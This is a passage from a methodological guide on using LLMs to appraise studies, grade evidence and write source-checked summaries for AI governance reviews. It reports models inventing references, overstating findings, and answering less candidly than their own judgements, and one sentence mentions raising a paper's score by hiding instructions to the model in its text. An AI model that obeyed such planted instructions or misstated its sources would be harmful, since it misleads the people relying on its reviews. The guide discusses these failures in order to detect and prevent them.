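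Other evidence on policy documents also suggests caution. When researchers had five LLMs compare ten public policy documents, the scores varied substantially by model. Three experts who compared two pairs of the documents agreed closely with one another, but the models' scores differed from theirs. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (Mathur, Rittner and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about 947 AGORA documents. Finding better passages didn't always produce better answers.

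A person can check everything in a smaller set of documents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) used an LLM to propose a value for every field. A researcher then compared each provision with the original law and confirmed or corrected each value. The dataset keeps the original wording beside the English so readers can audit each decision. For laws in Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean, one model translated the text, another translated it back, and a person reviewed important differences.

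A team with only a few weeks could use the MIT map to find documents that may be relevant, then apply this fuller method to the 20 or 30 that matter most. It should also search for relevant laws in other ways, because nobody has yet shown how many the map misses. For any field that could change the advice, two people should code the law separately before they see the model's answer. If they disagree, the team should tell the decision-makers that the law is open to both readings.

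## Judging how far each study can be trusted

A correctly extracted number can still mislead if the study behind it was weak. In the first section's meta-analysis, effects of 4 and 10 points gave a combined effect of 5.2. If the study that found 10 points lost most of its participants before the final measurement, a reviewer might exclude it, which would leave an effect of 4. An agency that acts only on effects above 5 points would then decide not to act because of how one study was appraised.

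Appraisal matters most when the evidence is new. Other researchers have often spent years criticising and repeating an older study, and a reviewer can use their work. A preprint on AI may be three weeks old, and often nobody outside the team has checked it. Journal peer review is too slow to help. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 figure for major science journals, a median of 100 to 160 days from submission to publication.

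A team can hire its own experts to evaluate studies. *Benchmarking AI Research Evaluation*, a grant proposal from The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate policy-relevant papers, puts the cost at about $1,700 per paper. Between $700 and $900 of that goes to two evaluators, and the rest covers management, incentives for authors and overhead. Evaluating 30 preprints would therefore cost about $51,000 and take 60 days of experts' time, if each evaluator spends roughly a day on each paper. The Unjournal estimates that the cost might fall to about $400 per paper if AI could replace some of the human effort.

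According to the proposal, AI could cut costs and speed up evidence synthesis for urgent decisions, such as those on AI governance, if it could evaluate research reliably. If it is unreliable in particular ways, decision-makers need to know. The kind of unreliability matters as much as the amount. Overrating every paper by five points would leave their order unchanged, but always missing a particular flaw could let a whole group of weak studies through.

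An AI tool can fill in a risk-of-bias form, give a paper an overall score or list its flaws. A tool that does one of these well may do another badly.

### Filling in a risk-of-bias form

A risk-of-bias form breaks appraisal into small questions. RoB 2, Cochrane's form for randomised trials, has 22 questions in five areas, such as missing data and the choice of which results to report. Fixed rules turn the answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk, for each area and for the whole trial. According to *ROBoto2* (2025), a trained reviewer needs at least 30 minutes per trial. At that rate, the 53 studies in the earlier checking example would take more than 26 of the team's 40 hours.

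otto-SR's developers tested it on 345 studies from 12 reviews. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports its agreement with the original reviews' ratings, after blinded adjudicators had corrected them. On a scale that, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1, otto-SR scored 0.98 on RoB 2 and 0.95 on the Newcastle-Ottawa Scale, a form for observational studies. It scored 0.74 on QUADAS-2, a form for studies of diagnostic tests. The developers had compared otto-SR with graduate-level researchers on screening and extraction but did not do so here, so these scores have no human benchmark.

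Other results are less favourable. Claude 2's RoB 2 ratings of 100 trials showed only slight to fair agreement with human reviewers' ratings. When four chatbots appraised 20 systematic reviews, the best matched the experts 58% of the time on one form and 70% on another, and some chatbots were too lenient. Claude 2 dates from 2023, so the more favourable results may be partly due to newer models. The choice of agreement measure may also explain part of the difference.

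Both of the usual measures have the form

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

but they estimate chance agreement differently. Suppose people rate 95 of 100 trials as low risk and 5 as high risk, and a useless model rates all 100 as low risk. The model agrees with people on 95% of the trials. Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each rater gives each answer. Here that is 1 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05 = 95%, so the model scores 0.

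otto-SR's developers used Gwet's coefficient, which assumes that chance agreement is low when nearly all the answers are the same. With two possible answers, it is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average share of "low risk" ratings. In the example, *p* is 97.5% and chance agreement is about 5%. The useless model therefore scores (0.95 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) = 0.95, the same as otto-SR on observational studies.

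Otto-SR may still be useful despite this. Kappa has the opposite fault, since it can be low even when two careful reviewers agree on nearly everything. But a team needs to know how many of the high-risk studies otto-SR identified, and the three scores don't show that. Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026) designed a more informative test for ChatGPT-o3, using 50 trials from 50 meta-analyses. They compared its judgments with those of the original review authors and a separate panel that worked blind, and measured sensitivity and specificity as well as both kinds of agreement.

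None of these forms fits most research on AI. QUADAS-2 comes closest, because testing whether a tool can detect AI-written text is much like testing whether a scan can detect a tumour, and it is also the form on which otto-SR did worst. A team working on AI governance will probably have to write its own questions, such as:

- Could the model have seen the test questions during training?
- Did the researchers settle on their prompts before they saw the results?
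- Did every model get the same tools and the same number of attempts?
- Did people score the answers, or did another model?
- Does the paper name the exact model version?

An LLM can look for the answers and quote the supporting passages. A person can then judge how much each problem matters. Developers' tests of their own models raise further questions, which the worked case covers.

### Giving a paper an overall score

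*Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-5 Pro with The Unjournal's experts on 45 working papers, mostly in economics and social science. The paper is a draft from April 2026, and Reinstein directs The Unjournal.

The Unjournal usually has two experts evaluate each paper and score it from 0 to 100 on seven criteria. A score of 70 means the paper is better than 70% of the serious research the expert has come across in the same area in the past three years. GPT-5 Pro received each paper as a PDF, along with the same guidelines as the experts, in a single prompt. It had to write an assessment of about 1,000 words before giving any scores, and it couldn't look anything up. The prompt also included an instruction to ignore the authors' names and institutions, because AI reviewers can favour prestigious ones (discussed in a later section). The cost was just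 under a dollar per paper, according to the draft's appendix, *Results*.

The table below gives rank correlations, which are 1 when two raters put the papers in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

| Criterion | Between two experts | GPT-5 Pro and the experts' average | GPT-5 Pro's mean score minus the experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.432 | 0.517 | +6.4 |
| Claims and evidence | 0.400 | 0.388 | +4.0 |
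| Methods | 0.362 | 0.536 | +4.5 |
| Advancing knowledge | 0.179 | 0.459 | +7.9 |
| Logic and communication | 0.225 | 0.276 | +9.6 |
| Open science | −0.033 | 0.125 | −17.0 |
| Global relevance | 0.130 | 0.429 | +6.1 |

On overall quality, GPT-5 Pro seems to agree with the experts better than they agree with each other, but the comparison flatters the model. An expert's score reflects the paper's quality and also the expert's own tastes. Averaging two experts cancels out some of those tastes, so any sensible rating will correlate better with the average than with one expert's scores. To correct for this, Klotzbücher and colleagues use a version of the Spearman-Brown formula. They multiply the model's correlation by

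√((1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*)

where *k* is the number of experts per paper and *r* is the correlation between two experts. With *k* just under 1.9 and *r* = 0.432, this comes to about 0.86, and 0.517 × 0.86 = 0.444. GPT-5 Pro therefore agreed with a single expert about as well as another expert would.

This result is rough because it rests on so few papers. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between two experts runs from 0.13 to 0.66, so their true agreement could be well below the model's or well above it. The draft's figures also vary. A chart gives the correlation between experts as 0.38 instead of 0.432, apparently because it counts three pairs when a paper had three experts. On a subset of 33 papers in the appendix, the model's adjusted figure is 0.480 and the experts' figure is 0.472. The Unjournal's *Public Research Evaluation*, an earlier presentation, gave an unadjusted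 0.67 for 40 papers. The April figures all put GPT-5 Pro level with an expert or slightly above, but differences in the second decimal place mean very little.

GPT-5 Pro looks worse on the Pearson correlation, which reflects how far apart the scores are as well as their order. Two experts correlate at 0.565, while GPT-5 Pro correlates with their average at 0.342, before any adjustment. This suggests that experts tend to agree on which papers are unusually good or bad, and that GPT-5 Pro often misses them. That is a serious fault in appraisal, where recognising very weak papers matters most. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, with 0.567 compared with 0.584 for two experts on the smaller set of papers, so the fault may be specific to GPT-5 Pro.

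GPT-5 Pro did a little worse than an expert on "claims and evidence", the criterion closest to risk of bias. The same adjustment would lower its 0.388 to about 0.33, compared with 0.40 between two experts. It did better than an expert on methods. The sample is too small for either difference to be reliable.

The Unjournal selects research that it expects to have a high impact, and many of these papers are polished, so the comparison shows little about how GPT-5 Pro would handle a hasty preprint. The Unjournal also publishes its evaluations, so GPT-5 Pro may have been trained on some of them. Klotzbücher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

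### Inflated and compressed scores

GPT-5 Pro gave the 45 papers an average score of 80.6, while the experts gave them 74.2. When the experts rated a paper very high or very low, the model's score also tended to be less extreme. Klotzbücher and colleagues think this is probably because its training discouraged extreme answers, but they did not test that explanation.

Compressed scores can mislead a team that uses a cut-off or weights studies by their scores. Suppose a model moves every score halfway towards 80. A paper that experts would score at 40 then gets 60, and one they would score at 90 gets 85. A team that excludes anything below 50 would keep the weak paper, and a team that weights studies by score would give it too much weight relative to the strong one. Subtracting a fixed number of points from every score wouldn't restore the gap between them. The papers are still in the right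 order, so a team that only wants to know which ones to read most critically could use the scores as they are.

Some models score papers lower than experts do. On the 33 papers that both GPT-5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 rated, GPT-5 Pro's scores were on average 5.1 points above the experts' and Claude's were 7.6 points below. If a team switched from GPT-5 Pro to Claude halfway through a review, the average score would fall by about 13 points even if the quality of the papers stayed the same.

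Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, found similar differences on 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The organisers had rejected 100, accepted 100 as posters and chosen 100 for talks. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave the rejected papers a median score of 6 out of 10, compared with 4 from human reviewers. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave rejected papers and posters scores close to those of human reviewers, but gave the papers chosen for talks lower scores than they did.

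All three models gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones, but none separated the talks from the posters. The human scores did, but they had an advantage because the organisers used them to make their decisions. *Large language models for post-publication research evaluation* (2026) describes a similar pattern for published articles. Several models could tell articles that experts had recommended from the rest, but they did poorly at reproducing the experts' finer ratings.

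Two other findings suggest caution when using LLMs to assess research on AI governance. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that LLM scores are closer to human scores for papers that people rate highly, so they are least reliable for weaker papers. *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (2025) reports that LLM scores correlate with expert scores most strongly in the health and physical sciences and most weakly in the arts and humanities. A team should therefore not assume that a model tested on medical trials can judge a legal analysis equally well.

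AI scores are safer for deciding what people should look at than for deciding what to exclude. The Unjournal already uses a dashboard of combined AI and human ratings to suggest which papers deserve an expert evaluation, and it warns that the scores aren't grades of research quality.

### Finding the flaws

A named flaw is more useful to a reviewer than a score, because the reviewer can check it against the paper. The Unjournal's pilot therefore also tested whether the model identified the same problems as the experts, using an LLM to judge how well the two lists matched.

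Human evaluators found a unit-conversion error in one paper that used expert forecasts. The model instead criticised the wording of a question about the cost of amino acids, a problem the paper had already acknowledged. The LLM judge scored these two criticisms as a 90% match. The Unjournal's staff noticed the judge's mistake only when they read the criticisms side by side.

Another paper predicted where forests could regrow. The experts put it at the 50th percentile and GPT-5 Pro at the 87th. One of the experts' main objections was that the prediction model was trained on data from the period it was meant to predict, which would make it look more accurate than it was. GPT-5 Pro's nearest criticisms seemed to be about whether the results would hold elsewhere. The judge called that a 75% match and reported that GPT-5 Pro had covered 88% of the experts' concerns. Either GPT-5 Pro identified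 most of the problems and gave them too little weight, or it missed the most important one and the judge overlooked this.

The model did better on other papers. On one, the judge found that it had raised all three of the experts' main criticisms, at least in part, and The Unjournal's staff considered this a good match. On a meta-analysis about child development, it raised only 40% of the experts' points. The experts focused on clinical cut-offs and on whether a measure of development was valid in India. The model's comments were mostly about the statistics of meta-analysis. This could mean that the model is better at assessing general methods than issues specific to a field, but The Unjournal describes all these results as very preliminary.

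Using an LLM as the judge makes the overall figures hard to interpret. In the main version of this comparison, GPT-5.2 Pro listed the key issues in 14 papers and also judged whether they matched the experts' list, so it may have judged its own wording too generously. A match score of 30% was enough to count a concern as covered. The project's page on criticisms, also titled *Results*, explains that the figures can also understate the model's performance. The experts' list includes only the issues that The Unjournal's managers considered most important, so a valid criticism from the model can count as a false alarm. The Unjournal has people checking the matches, but they haven't finished.

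Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by having scientists judge every criticism directly. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI agents that could read the papers, supplementary files and code. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. On a measure that combined all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored about the same as the best human reviewer.

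This is stronger evidence than any comparison of scores, but part of GPT-5.2's lead may come from the instructions. Kim and colleagues told the AI reviewers to list at most five criticisms, and they listed 4.2 on average. Human reviewers listed 8.8, which could include minor points such as typing errors. The human reviews may still have contained more good criticisms in total. If the best human reviewers wrote about as much as the average one, their reviews had roughly 4.2 each (48.2% of 8.8), compared with about 2.5 in GPT-5.2's (60% of 4.2). All 82 papers were later published, so the study doesn't show whether an AI reviewer can recognise a paper that nobody should rely on.

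The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the best human. Most of their mistakes came from lacking knowledge of a subfield's conventions, losing track of material across long papers and supplements, or exaggerating minor problems. A human reviewer who knows these weaknesses can check AI criticisms more efficiently, starting with any claim that something is missing, because it may be in an appendix.

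About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned. An AI reviewer found 27.1% of the points in a given human review, while a second human found 25.8%. Adding an AI reviewer to a human appraisal is therefore likely to raise new issues. A second AI reviewer would help less, because AI reviewers repeated one another's points far more often than human reviewers did.

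A team can also ask the model only whether the paper contains an error serious enough to undermine its conclusions. This narrower question suits a short deadline because it leaves out comments on style and novelty, which don't affect whether a result is right. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025) describes a test of this approach by Zhang and Abernethy on withdrawn preprints. The strongest reasoning models did best, but Zhang and Abernethy still recommended human oversight, and they too used an LLM to judge the answers.

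### Rerunning the analysis

An AI agent with access to a study's data and code can test the methods as well as read the paper. Kim and colleagues give the example of a physical science paper that developed a method for simulating molecules. Part of the method can fail when two of its inputs are nearly identical. One of three agents, which included GPT-5.2, found the relevant line in the submitted code, ran a small version of the calculation with such inputs and got an error. It also quoted the software's documentation, which warns of the problem. This gave the authors something specific to check, though it didn't show that any of the paper's results were wrong. Authors had submitted code for 74% of the 82 papers, and few human reviewers have time to run it.

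How much a rerun can reveal depends on what the agent changes.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate figures from the numbers in the paper | Impossible totals, wrong percentages or p-values | Errors in the data or the code |
| Run the authors' code on their data | Reported results that the code doesn't produce | Any mistake that is in the code itself |
| Change one reasonable choice, such as which outliers to drop | A result that depends on that choice | Faults in how the authors collected the data |
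| Repeat the study with new data | A result that was due to chance or to an unusual sample | A flaw that both studies share |

Running the forest paper's code would have reproduced the published figure without exposing the mistake, which was in the choice of information to train on. Someone has to notice that choice before an agent can test it by leaving out the suspect information and measuring how much the accuracy falls.

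The agent's own choices need checking too. Klotzbücher and colleagues cite research by Asher and others in which small changes in how people framed a task shifted an AI's results in a consistent direction. The effect is similar to an analyst trying several methods and keeping the one that gives the desired answer. A team can reduce this risk by writing down the analysis plan before the agent starts, using neutral wording and logging every run, including failed ones.

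Rerunning a test of an AI model can be easy, since it may only require sending the same questions again. But a different result doesn't prove that the original was wrong, because the developer may have changed or withdrawn the version that the study used, and a model can give different answers to the same question. The agent should repeat the test several times and compare how far its results are from the published one with how much they vary between runs.

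### What agreement with experts shows

Most tests of AI appraisal treat experts' judgements as the correct answers, but experts often disagree. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, had two committees independently review about 10% of the submissions. Kim and colleagues report that about half of the papers one committee accepted were rejected by the other. If two committees each accepted a quarter of papers at random, the figure would be 75%, so the reviewers recognised quality to some extent, but chance played a large part.

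When experts disagree this much, a model can match them without being very good. If two experts' scores correlate at 0.432, a perfect measure of what experts have in common would correlate at about 0.77 with The Unjournal's averages. GPT-5 Pro's correlation is 0.517, about two thirds of that. Its ranking is as good as another expert's, but that is a modest standard because one expert isn't reliable enough, which is why a team would normally use two.

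A model can also agree with experts more often than they agree with one another. For *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), researchers asked 50 people with relevant degrees to compare pairs of AI-written research reports. Two people who saw the same pair agreed 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual participants 68% of the time.

GPT-5.5 agreed with experts more often than they agreed with each other because it was good at predicting what most of them would prefer. Suppose 70% of experts prefer the same report in each pair. Two experts chosen at random will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a judge that always sides with the majority will agree with 70% of them. GPT-5.5 was therefore close to the highest possible score, although with only ten pairs the confidence interval runs from 54% to 80%. The test can't show whether the experts preferred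 the better report.

The same problem applies to every comparison with experts. If both the experts and the model favour a well-written paper with a flawed design, they will agree and both be wrong. As in the screening tests, a model also loses marks for finding a real error that the experts overlooked. Someone could also raise a paper's score by hiding instructions to the model in the text. A later section covers this kind of manipulation.

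Agreement with experts is more informative when they had good reason to be confident. The Unjournal plans to focus on criticisms that several evaluators made, especially those that the paper's authors accepted, since authors have little reason to admit to errors that aren't real. But these errors are often easier to find, so a model may score higher on them than on flaws that only one specialist would notice.

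### Testing a tool on known errors

A better test would use papers whose flaws are already known. A team can make its own by taking a few sound papers and changing one thing in each, such as swapping the two groups, converting a unit wrongly or replacing a standard deviation with a standard error. It then runs the tool on both versions and counts how many of the planted errors it finds and how many false alarms it raises on the originals. The answers can't be in the tool's training data because the team has only just created them. But planted errors are usually simpler than real ones, and a tool that spots a wrong unit may still miss a bad comparison group.

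Papers that their authors have corrected or withdrawn contain more realistic errors. The tool should be given the original version, and the correction should be more recent than the tool's training data, which might otherwise include the answer. Later attempts to repeat a study would be better still, since they test the result itself, but they may take years. For research on AI, the model under study may no longer be available by then.

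The results of such a test can help a team decide how to use the tool. Suppose a review includes 100 studies, 10 of which have a serious flaw. The tool flags 8 of those 10 and also 18 of the 90 sound studies. If a person appraises only the 26 flagged studies, at half an hour each, the work takes 13 hours instead of 50. But the tool misses two seriously flawed studies, which could seriously distort the review's conclusions if they are the largest. A person should therefore also appraise the studies that carry the most weight, even if the tool hasn't flagged them.

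The team can save more time by recalculating the main result without each flagged study in turn, then without all of them. If the decision stays the same, the team doesn't need to settle exactly how serious the flaws are before the deadline. If the decision changes, as it did when dropping one study lowered the effect from 5.2 to 4, the team should spend its remaining hours on the studies that changed it, and ask an outside expert about them if it can afford one.

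## Writing the summary so that every claim has a source

After appraisal, the team has a table of results and a judgment of how far to trust each one. It still has to work out what the results show together and explain that to someone who may read only the first page.

### Pooling the results or describing them

The team first has to decide whether the studies are similar enough for a meta-analysis. In *What rebuilding a systematic review taught me about using AI responsibly*, Du describes a simple test from medical research. Before extracting a number, Du writes a sentence saying which patients it describes, what the comparison was, which outcome the study measured and when. If the sentences for two studies differ, putting their numbers in the same spreadsheet column doesn't make them comparable.

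Suppose three studies of labels on AI-written political messages asked readers for their opinion immediately and found a drop of 6 points. Three others of the same size asked a week later and found no drop. The average of 3 points is wrong for both times and hides that the effect fades. The team should instead write a structured description that groups the studies by timing, reports the same items in the same order for each group (number of studies and readers, range of effects, main weaknesses) and explains the grouping. Without a fixed structure, a writer can easily dwell on the studies that support one answer.

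Counting significant results is a poor substitute for pooling. In the data extraction example, each of the five studies of labels found an effect of 2 points with a p-value of about 0.16. The pooled effect is also 2 points, but with a standard error of 0.63 and a p-value of about 0.002, so "None of the five studies found a significant effect" would be true but misleading. If the team can't pool the studies, it should at least report their direction. All five point towards lower agreement, which would happen only about 3% of the time if labels did nothing.

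### Grading certainty and putting it into words

Most medical reviewers grade certainty with a system called GRADE, which has four levels. They grade each outcome separately, using all the studies that measured it. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high" and evidence from observational studies usually starts at "low". Reviewers lower the grade if the studies have serious flaws, produce conflicting results, give an imprecise estimate or don't quite match the question, or if unfavourable results probably went unpublished. They can raise the grade if the effect is very large.

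Each level has its own wording, so a reader can tell the grade from the sentence.

| Certainty | Wording |
|---|---|
| High | Labels lower agreement |
| Moderate | Labels probably lower agreement |
| Low | Labels may lower agreement |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain about whether labels lower agreement |

In AI governance, the most common reason to lower a grade will probably be that the studies tested a model the developer has since replaced, so they match the question poorly. GRADE also has no obvious starting level for a benchmark score or an incident report. A team that borrows GRADE's wording for such evidence should explain each grade in a sentence beside it.

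The grade should apply to the claim the decision depends on. The two invented studies in the first section gave a combined effect of 5.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3.4 to 7.0. The team could be fairly confident that there is an effect, but not that it exceeds 5 points. If the agency will act only on an effect above 5 points, the summary should say that the evidence is too imprecise to show whether the effect is that large.

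An LLM polishing the text may replace "may lower" with "lowers" for style, which raises the grade from low to high. It is safest to insert these phrases from the table of grades after the last AI edit.

### References that do not exist

An LLM that writes from memory can cite an article that does not exist. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) gives an example with real authors who have published together, a real journal, and plausible volume and page numbers. Its DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication, starts like the journal's other DOIs but does not link to any publication. Such a reference can fool a specialist, but it is the easiest writing error to catch because anyone can look the article up.

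Many authors evidently don't check that the works they cite exist. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every 2024 and 2025 paper from three language technology conferences and their workshops. Software picked out references whose titles matched nothing in the main databases, and the researchers then checked these by hand. In 2025, 275 of 10,606 papers (2.6%) cited at least one work that they couldn't match to a real publication, compared with 20 of 7,236 (0.3%) in 2024. The true share is probably higher, because the software considered only references that mentioned arXiv or the conferences' own publications.

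Estimates for other fields are lower. Naddaf and Quill report that *Nature*'s news team and a company that sells reference checks screened more than 4,000 publications from five large publishers. The journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and found 65 with at least one invalid reference, about 1.6% of the sample. In biomedicine, Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) covers the first seven weeks of the year. The rate in 2023 was one in 2,828. The methods differ too much to rank the fields, but both analyses that compared years found a steep rise.

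### South Africa's draft AI policy

In 2026, South Africa's government withdrew a draft national AI policy because of invented references. Cabinet had approved the draft on 25 March, and the government published it for comment on 10 April, according to *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), from the government news agency SAnews. The draft proposed a national AI commission, an ethics board and a regulator. DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) notes that the draft also advocated "vigilant human oversight" of AI.

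The news outlet News24 then checked the references and found that at least 6 of the 67 academic sources did not exist, according to The Next Web's *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy*. The journals were real, but editors at three of them confirmed that they had never published the articles. On 26 April, 16 days after publication, the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft. Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) quotes his explanation that the drafters had most plausibly included AI-generated citations without properly verifying them.

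In September, Malatsi added that his office had examined the draft's substance closely but assumed the references were sound, because it expected staff to declare any use of AI (iAfrica, *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*). He now says that using AI for research or drafting is unethical only if undeclared. A declaration would have warned his office to check the references, but somebody would still have had to look them up.

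The formal withdrawal appeared in the Government Gazette of 12 June. By then the department had suspended two officials and was still investigating, according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). A panel of seven is reviewing the document and replacing the flawed citations. In May, the department told Parliament that a revised policy would go to Cabinet by November 2026 and be released for comment in January 2027, according to Reuters' *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal*. By September, the minister was aiming to take it to Cabinet by the end of March 2027, according to *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026). The World Bank has left South Africa off its map of countries with a national AI strategy, citing the withdrawal.

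Readers could no longer tell which of the policy's proposals had evidence behind them, even if, as Malatsi told Parliament, much of its content had not faced significant challenge. One person could have looked up all 67 references in under six hours, at five minutes each. If the new timetable holds, the revised draft will reach Cabinet about a year after the first.

Deloitte made a similar mistake in Australia in 2025, in a report on an automated system for penalising welfare recipients. It had charged the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations about A$440,000 for the work. An academic noticed that the report cited works that did not exist, and it also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o and repaid part of the fee. The department kept the report and its recommendations, whereas South Africa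 had to start again. In both cases, an outsider found the errors after publication.

### Real references that do not support the claim

Looking up a reference shows only that the work exists. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) took three open-weight models' answers to unsolved biomedical questions and tested whether the cited works supported the claims beside them. Of 4,649 citations to real works, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% did not support it. These figures are approximate, because LLMs appear to have judged the matches and a second judge put the unsupported share at 10.6%.

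Research agents' scores on such tests vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On another, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality.

How partial support is counted can account for a gap of that size. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores full support as 1, partial support as 0 and no support as −1. On that scale, the *OpenBioRQ* citations would average 0.374 − 0.159 = 0.215. Counting only full support gives 37%, while including partial support gives 84%. A vendor could truthfully advertise either percentage, so a team should ask whether the figure includes partial support.

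A high accuracy score can also hide missing citations, because an agent that cited a source only for its safest sentence could score 100%. *DeepTRACE* (2025) therefore uses two measures. Citation accuracy is the share of an answer's citations that support their statements. Citation thoroughness is the share of possible supporting links between statements and sources that the answer cites. In the paper's worked example, 4 of 7 citations are accurate (57%), but there are 10 possible links, so those 4 citations give a thoroughness of 40%.

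Sometimes an AI agent finds evidence for a claim but doesn't cite it beside the claim. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) examined claims that had support somewhere in the pages an agent found. The source cited beside the claim supported only 30% to 46% of them. For others, the support was in a source cited elsewhere in the answer, or in one the agent had found but never cited. If the cited source doesn't support a claim, a reviewer should therefore check the agent's other sources before deleting it. Claims with no support in any of the pages were less accurate, so reviewers should delete those first.

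### Claims that go further than the study

The hardest error to notice is a sentence that cites the right paper and gets its subject right but claims slightly too much. Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles they summarised. They looked for three changes:

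- from a statement about a measured group to one about a whole category, such as "patients benefit"
- from the past tense to the present
- from a finding to a recommendation

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a conclusion this broad. The table shows how many of the models' 100 summaries did.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
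| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Every model in the table except Claude was more likely to draw a broad conclusion when told to be accurate. Lowering the temperature (which controls how random the output is) from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, though the researchers tested this on only some of the models.

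According to one abstract, a weekly dose of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 summarized the drug as "effective and safe" for them, leaving out the dose and the 26 weeks and adding a claim about safety. Using "may" or "suggests", as many of the broad summaries did, weakens a claim but doesn't restore the limits on whom it covers.

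For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the LLM summaries with ones that medical experts had written for other doctors. The LLM summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad conclusion. The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which overstates the difference because an odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities. If 20% of the experts' summaries contained a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 55% of the LLM summaries did, which is less than three times the experts' share.

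The study used the original papers' wording as its standard and did not test whether the broader conclusions were true. Some of the changes, especially from past to present tense, may be harmless. But a team that claims to report a study's finding has to keep to what the study found, and can argue for a broader claim separately.

Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest models in their study in March 2025, and the evidence on later models comes from different tasks. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that LLMs rated broad, unquantified statements more highly than laypeople or scientists did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred such statements for reporting science, while people did not. The study tested how models interpret these statements, not how they summarise papers.

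*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested models as recent as GPT-6 Astra on 40 research questions that nobody had answered. When asked for a judgement, Astra correctly classed 98% of them as unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Models also overstated what related papers had established. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had a larger gap between their judgements and their answers, so we can't assume that newer models are free of the problem.

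In the same test, Zyskind found a partial remedy. The models recognised most of their overstatements when asked to check the papers' full texts as a separate task. Astra's plain reporting rose from 8% to 95% when its answer was built from those checks and the model's own judgement, instead of being written freely.

### From the extraction table to a checked sentence

A team can prevent many of these errors by controlling the material the model writes from, and catch most of the rest by checking the summary in a fixed order.

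1. Write from the extraction table. Give the model the extracted results, the appraisals and the certainty grades, and have it mark each sentence with the rows it used. Software then adds the references from the team's own library. Since the model never writes a reference, it has no chance to invent one.
2. Attach a passage to each claim. This is the excerpt saved during extraction, plus any passage that limits the result, such as the age of the participants or the version of the AI model.
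3. Resolve every reference by machine. A script looks up each DOI and compares the title, authors and year with those in the reference, since an invented reference can carry another paper's DOI. A person looks up whatever fails.
4. Have a person compare each claim with its passage. They should match on who or what the researchers studied, the comparison, the outcome, the timing, the number and the strength of the wording. The person marks the support as full, partial or absent, and rewrites or removes anything less than full.

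The third step will raise false alarms. Sakai and colleagues' software flagged 2,950 papers, but they confirmed an unmatched reference in only 295. The others were flagged mostly because the software misread references or matched titles poorly. When a lookup fails, Naddaf and Quill suggest trying the link, then a web search, then the journal's archive. Laws and system cards usually have no DOI, so a person has to check references to them against the saved copies. A reference that passes can still lead to an invented study, which the next section discusses.

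An LLM can do a first pass of the fourth step, as a separate task in which it is given the full text. It shouldn't replace the person, because the models in Zyskind's test caught most but not all of the overstatements. If a brief makes 60 claims and each comparison takes four minutes, the person needs four hours.

Some claims can't be traced to a single passage. The source for a pooled estimate is the analysis file and the list of studies in it. The source for a claim like "no study has tested labels on older voters" is the search record, and the sentence should give the date of the search and say that it found no such study. Du also warns that an absence of reported harm is not proof of safety, which matters for any AI system that few people have tested.

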